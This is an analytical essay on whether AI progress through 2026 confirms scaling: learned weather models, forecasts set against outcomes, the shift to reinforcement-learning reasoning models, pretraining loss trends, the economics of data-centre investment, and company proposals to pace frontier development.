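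This is close to what the technical account predicts, but the companies' role also matters. Meteorologists had known about neural networks for decades, but it was firms with plenty of chips and AI researchers that made them work at this level. Better data and hardware may explain the timing, or the field may have needed outsiders with different habits. The interviews can't settle this, because Martin and Lin chose most of their participants for their exposure to AI and asked how the two approaches fit together rather than what would have happened without the companies.

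The new models were also small. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet, although Google could have paid for a network thousands of times larger. Weather forecasting is therefore much better evidence for learning from data than for scaling. It also counts against the idea that firms with large data centres will build enormous models in every field they enter.

Whether the learned models are better depends on who uses them. At one workshop, forecasters told a GraphCast researcher that they couldn't use the model's output because it had "no physical consistency". The researcher offered to optimise for the metrics they cared about. But people who manage water supplies or predict air quality feed weather forecasts into their own physical models, which assume that temperature, pressure and humidity are consistent with one another. One company head complained of forecasts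 that combined 80-degree heat with two feet of snow. According to Martin and Lin, technology platforms and financial firms adopted the new models most readily, while reinsurers were much slower.

The comparison between states and companies has a serious flaw, because the companies trained their models on the states' work. All the early models learned from ERA-5, a European record of past weather. Its makers used a physics-based model to turn scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. The neural networks therefore learned physics indirectly from the programs they were supposed to replace, which one interviewee called "a model training a model". Some Chinese models learned from American ones in a similar way.

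Some companies are now trying to train weather models directly on observations, especially from satellites. If they matched the agencies' forecasts without ERA-5, that would be a cleaner test of whether learning from data can replace built-in physics. It still wouldn't be a clean comparison of private and public organisation, because some of the satellite companies also get money from NASA and the US military.

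## Predictions set against events, and why spending continued

Supporters and critics of scaling also made forecasts, and two from February 2025 conflicted sharply. Sam Altman wrote on his blog that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. MacKenzie quotes his conclusion that any amount of extra money buys "continuous and predictable gains". The same month, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had already failed.

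Marcus expected the new reasoning models to help for a while, mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can produce huge amounts of training data with checked answers. He doubted they would handle open-ended problems or stop making things up. He also thought many AI companies would never earn back their investments, and told readers to "expect a major correction, possibly soon".

Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, gave a more specific reason for doubt in a December 2024 talk. He said compute was growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data".

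### How the forecasts turned out

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. The table gives some of his results, from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events.

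| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
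| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd concludes that almost everyone expected too little, except company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Elon Musk, for example, predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and had argued in March 2025 that there was a good chance of AGI by 2030. Shorter-range forecasts did better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated performance on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

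Marcus's record is mixed. He was right that mathematics and coding would benefit most from the new methods, but he badly underestimated how much progress they would bring. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the coming progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". By early December 2026 the correction hadn't come, and the revenue figures are hard to reconcile with his expectation that unreliable models would disappoint customers. His forecast that many AI companies would lose their investors' money could still prove right.

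Sutskever's warning is harder to judge. DeepSeek trained its V4.1-Flash model on 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as V3, so developers were still finding or making more text. One specialist told MacKenzie that AI systems might produce reliable new data themselves. Another, Lonneke van der Plas, had seen the opposite in Maltese, where much of the online text is bad machine translation and a model trained on all of it is much worse than one trained on a careful selection. The limit Sutskever described may well be real, but it has not stopped progress so far.

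### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reasoning

OpenAI publicly tested a larger pretraining run in February 2025, eight days after Marcus's article, when it released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 performed about as well or better on many tasks.

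The models that overtook it relied on reinforcement learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. Developers give a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programs that have to pass tests.
2. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including its intermediate steps.
3. A program marks the attempts.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that successful attempts become more likely.

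Models trained this way often learn to write longer solutions, in which they check their work and start again after a mistake, so they use more compute for each answer. The method still depends on pretraining, because it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. A thousand attempts at a problem provide about ten successes to learn from if the model solves it once in 100 attempts, but probably none if it solves it once in a million. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what lets the model access it.

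Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in December 2026 that show how much the new stage added. The figures are scores from Anthropic's internal capability index, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
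|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

More pretraining added ten points, while o3 gained 22 with hardly any improvement in pretraining loss. The comparison leaves out cost, and reasoning models use extra compute for every answer. Still, GPT-4.5 did have a lower loss, as a scaling law would predict. OpenAI withdrew it because the improvement was not worth the price when there was a cheaper way to build better models.

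### Pretraining improves again

OpenAI's loss figures show a long pause followed by a sharp improvement. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's internal code. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure almost three years later. Marcus was therefore describing a real pause in early 2025, at least at OpenAI.

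Then the losses fell much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fits a line that drops by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric average) probability a model gives to the correct next token rises from about 40% to 47%.

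The measurements have weaknesses. The test data is small and private, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

A more important gap for explaining scaling is that OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would show whether the recent gains came from larger runs or better methods. Some evidence from Anthropic suggests better methods. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If training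 compute had grown 4.5-fold a year since GPT-4, a model from March 2026 would have needed about 90 times as much as GPT-4.

McCandlish's figure covers single training runs, not the experiments behind them, so Anthropic may have needed far more compute to discover the methods than to use them. Still, the figure is strong evidence that some of the best models of 2026 were ahead for reasons other than record-sized training runs.

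### Does this confirm scaling or redefine it?

If scaling means increasing model size, data and compute with little change in method, reinforcement learning is a borderline case. It added a new stage to training, but the results of that stage also improve with more compute. When OpenAI introduced o1, it showed that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, both in training and in answering. Pachocki would count this as support for scaling, having argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

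Whether the forecasts were right depends on which claim they were about.

| Claim | What would count against it | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs alone will keep producing models worth their cost | A much larger model that its developer soon withdraws | GPT-4.5 counts against it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute caused the gains of 2026 |
| More compute across pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering will keep producing better models | Ability levels off while total compute keeps growing | It has held so far |
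| Whatever works best will use a lot of compute | Almost nothing | It cannot fail |

The last claim is untestable because compute gets cheaper every year, so researchers use more of it for almost everything. Supporters who move from the first claim to the last as results come in can never be wrong, but their claim no longer explains anything. To avoid this, a forecaster has to name the inputs and the measure of success beforehand. Todd named the inputs in March 2025, when he wrote that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the models would all keep working through 2028. Branwen's 2020 forecast about larger models was also specific enough to fail.

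Critics can widen their claims too. Marcus wrote that scaling might be part of the solution but that reliable AI would probably need "genuinely new ideas". He didn't say in advance whether reinforcement learning on a large language model would count as a new idea. He was right if it does, but probably wrong if it doesn't, because it produced much of what he thought unlikely.

Some newer forecasts will be easier to check. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's recent rate, losses would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast would therefore be a better test if it named the abilities. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current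 rate or accelerate dramatically. No outcome could contradict that forecast, though it is a reasonable statement of uncertainty.

### Paying for a flattening curve

Altman's word "logarithm" implies diminishing returns, since each equal step in ability costs a multiple of the one before. Ord examines the problem in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for language, the compute a developer needs is

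C = k·a^20

where a is accuracy and k is a constant. Ten per cent more accuracy takes 1.1^20, or 6.7 times, as much compute. Ord notes that computer scientists seldom consider a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow this steeply. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before.

This measure makes scaling look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes the part of the loss that no model could remove. Ord also reads the bend in Hoffmann's curve as a sign of even poorer returns, but a curve approaching a floor would bend the same way. And he assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor, whereas Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. His main point still holds, because visible improvements did need enormous increases in resources.

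Ord suggests that companies kept spending partly because early models were cheap, so a rich company could afford to multiply the cost thousands of times. Income may also rise much faster than accuracy. In his formula, ten times the compute makes a model about 12% more accurate. If that model earns more than ten times as much, each larger investment brings a better return than the last, and the industry ends up with a few companies investing all they can. If it earns only twice as much, further investment eventually becomes unprofitable.

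Nobody has measured that relationship, but the totals show how much investors are relying on growth. MacKenzie cites Morgan Stanley's August 2025 estimate that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028, or about $725 billion a year. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Many other companies also pay for data centres, so the two figures don't cover the same companies, but existing AI revenue can't explain spending on this scale.

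Falling costs also put pressure on the leading companies. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year. Together, these would cut the cost of matching a given model about 4.5-fold in one year, or 20-fold in two. A company that stopped investing would soon be selling something that many rivals could make cheaply. Because a company can charge a high price only while its models are better than its rivals', it has a reason to keep training new ones even when each improvement costs more.

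MacKenzie adds two motives. One is the belief that AI is a winner-takes-all business, which can make a tiny improvement worth a fortune. Suppose two companies split a $100 billion-a-year market equally, and the one with the slightly better model would get 80% of it. Getting ahead is worth an extra $30 billion a year to either company, even if customers barely notice the difference. If both spend $20 billion trying, they may each end up with the same share as before and $20 billion less.

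So far, the belief looks exaggerated. Marcus wrote in 2025 that companies were in a price war because they all knew the same recipe, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company may act on the belief even if it is false, which supports the political-economy account's claim that market structure affects how much companies spend.

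The other motive is the hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to general intelligence or something beyond it. A 2% chance of $10 trillion would be worth $200 billion to a company that didn't mind the risk. This hope is hard to refute, because believers can always say that the change needs one more model. But models' results in mathematics in 2026 give it some support, since a modest fall in pretraining loss, along with better reinforcement learning, came with a dramatic change in what models could do. Investors could not have known this when they paid for the data centres.

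### A theory that fits both boom and crash

The spending could end in a sudden market collapse. MacKenzie observes that a logarithmic curve suggests a gentler end, with each new model a little more disappointing than the last, but financial markets rarely behave like this. Fear of missing out keeps prices rising until some event, perhaps a small one, makes them collapse. He thinks DeepSeek's success nearly caused such a collapse in early 2025.

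A supporter of the political-economy account could explain continued growth in investment as the pursuit of a monopoly, and a collapse as overbuilding of the kind seen with railways and the internet. Explaining opposite outcomes equally well is the same flaw Elster warned against in claims about profits and losses. Supporters have also made few dated forecasts, so their record is harder to check than Marcus's or Todd's.

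They could make the account testable by saying how money and technical results should come apart:

- If investment fell sharply while models were still improving on trend, finance would be setting the pace.
- If models stopped improving and investment continued for years, the spending would need some explanation other than results.
- If both slowed at about the same time, with disappointing models coming first, the technical account would explain it more simply.

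Investment kept growing while OpenAI's pretraining losses stopped improving between 2023 and 2025. This fits both the technical and the political-economy explanations, because OpenAI hadn't published the losses and investors could see that its models were improving through reinforcement learning.

A crash would also provide evidence about whether the boom had changed the direction of research. If researchers went on training large networks with less money, that would suggest the boom had mainly affected timing. If many of them moved to other methods that then did well, investment had probably been holding those methods back. Vertesi and colleagues' phrase "too big to fail" implies another prediction, that governments or business partners would rescue the leading projects.

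### Companies that want to slow down

In late 2026 the leaders of both companies said that AI was advancing too quickly, which bears on whether competition leaves them any choice. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed placing external evaluators in each company, then setting limits by agreement among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with other governments.

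Two months later he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

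The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model with wide uncertainty to estimate what these steps would change. It estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and researchers can apply what they learn to the postponed run. The group estimates that waiting 14 days with every new model would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

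The delay therefore shows that a leading company can choose to slow down a little, but not that it could withstand slowing down a lot. OpenAI may have lost more by slowing down. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't tell how much the pause set OpenAI back.

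Most of the proposals depend on rivals doing the same. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). We would expect this if each company feared falling behind by stopping alone, but also if established companies wanted rules to protect their lead, as critics said of Altman's 2023 request for licences. Publishing the loss figures counts slightly against the second explanation, since Pachocki acknowledges that they help OpenAI's competitors.

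None of these leaders suggested a different way of building AI. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The proposals are therefore evidence about whether companies can change the pace of scaling, but provide hardly any evidence about whether they could have chosen another method.

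Kaplan's reply to OpenAI could lead to a better test. Pachocki had suggested that companies use pretraining loss to set shared limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but objects that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. He also warns that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

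That warning is a prediction about incentives. If companies adopted the limit and moved their chips to reinforcement learning within months, a change in the rules would have redirected research while the technical evidence stayed the same. Historians of AI have very few cases like that. But the shift would be between two stages of training a large network, so it would reveal little about how well entirely different methods might have worked.
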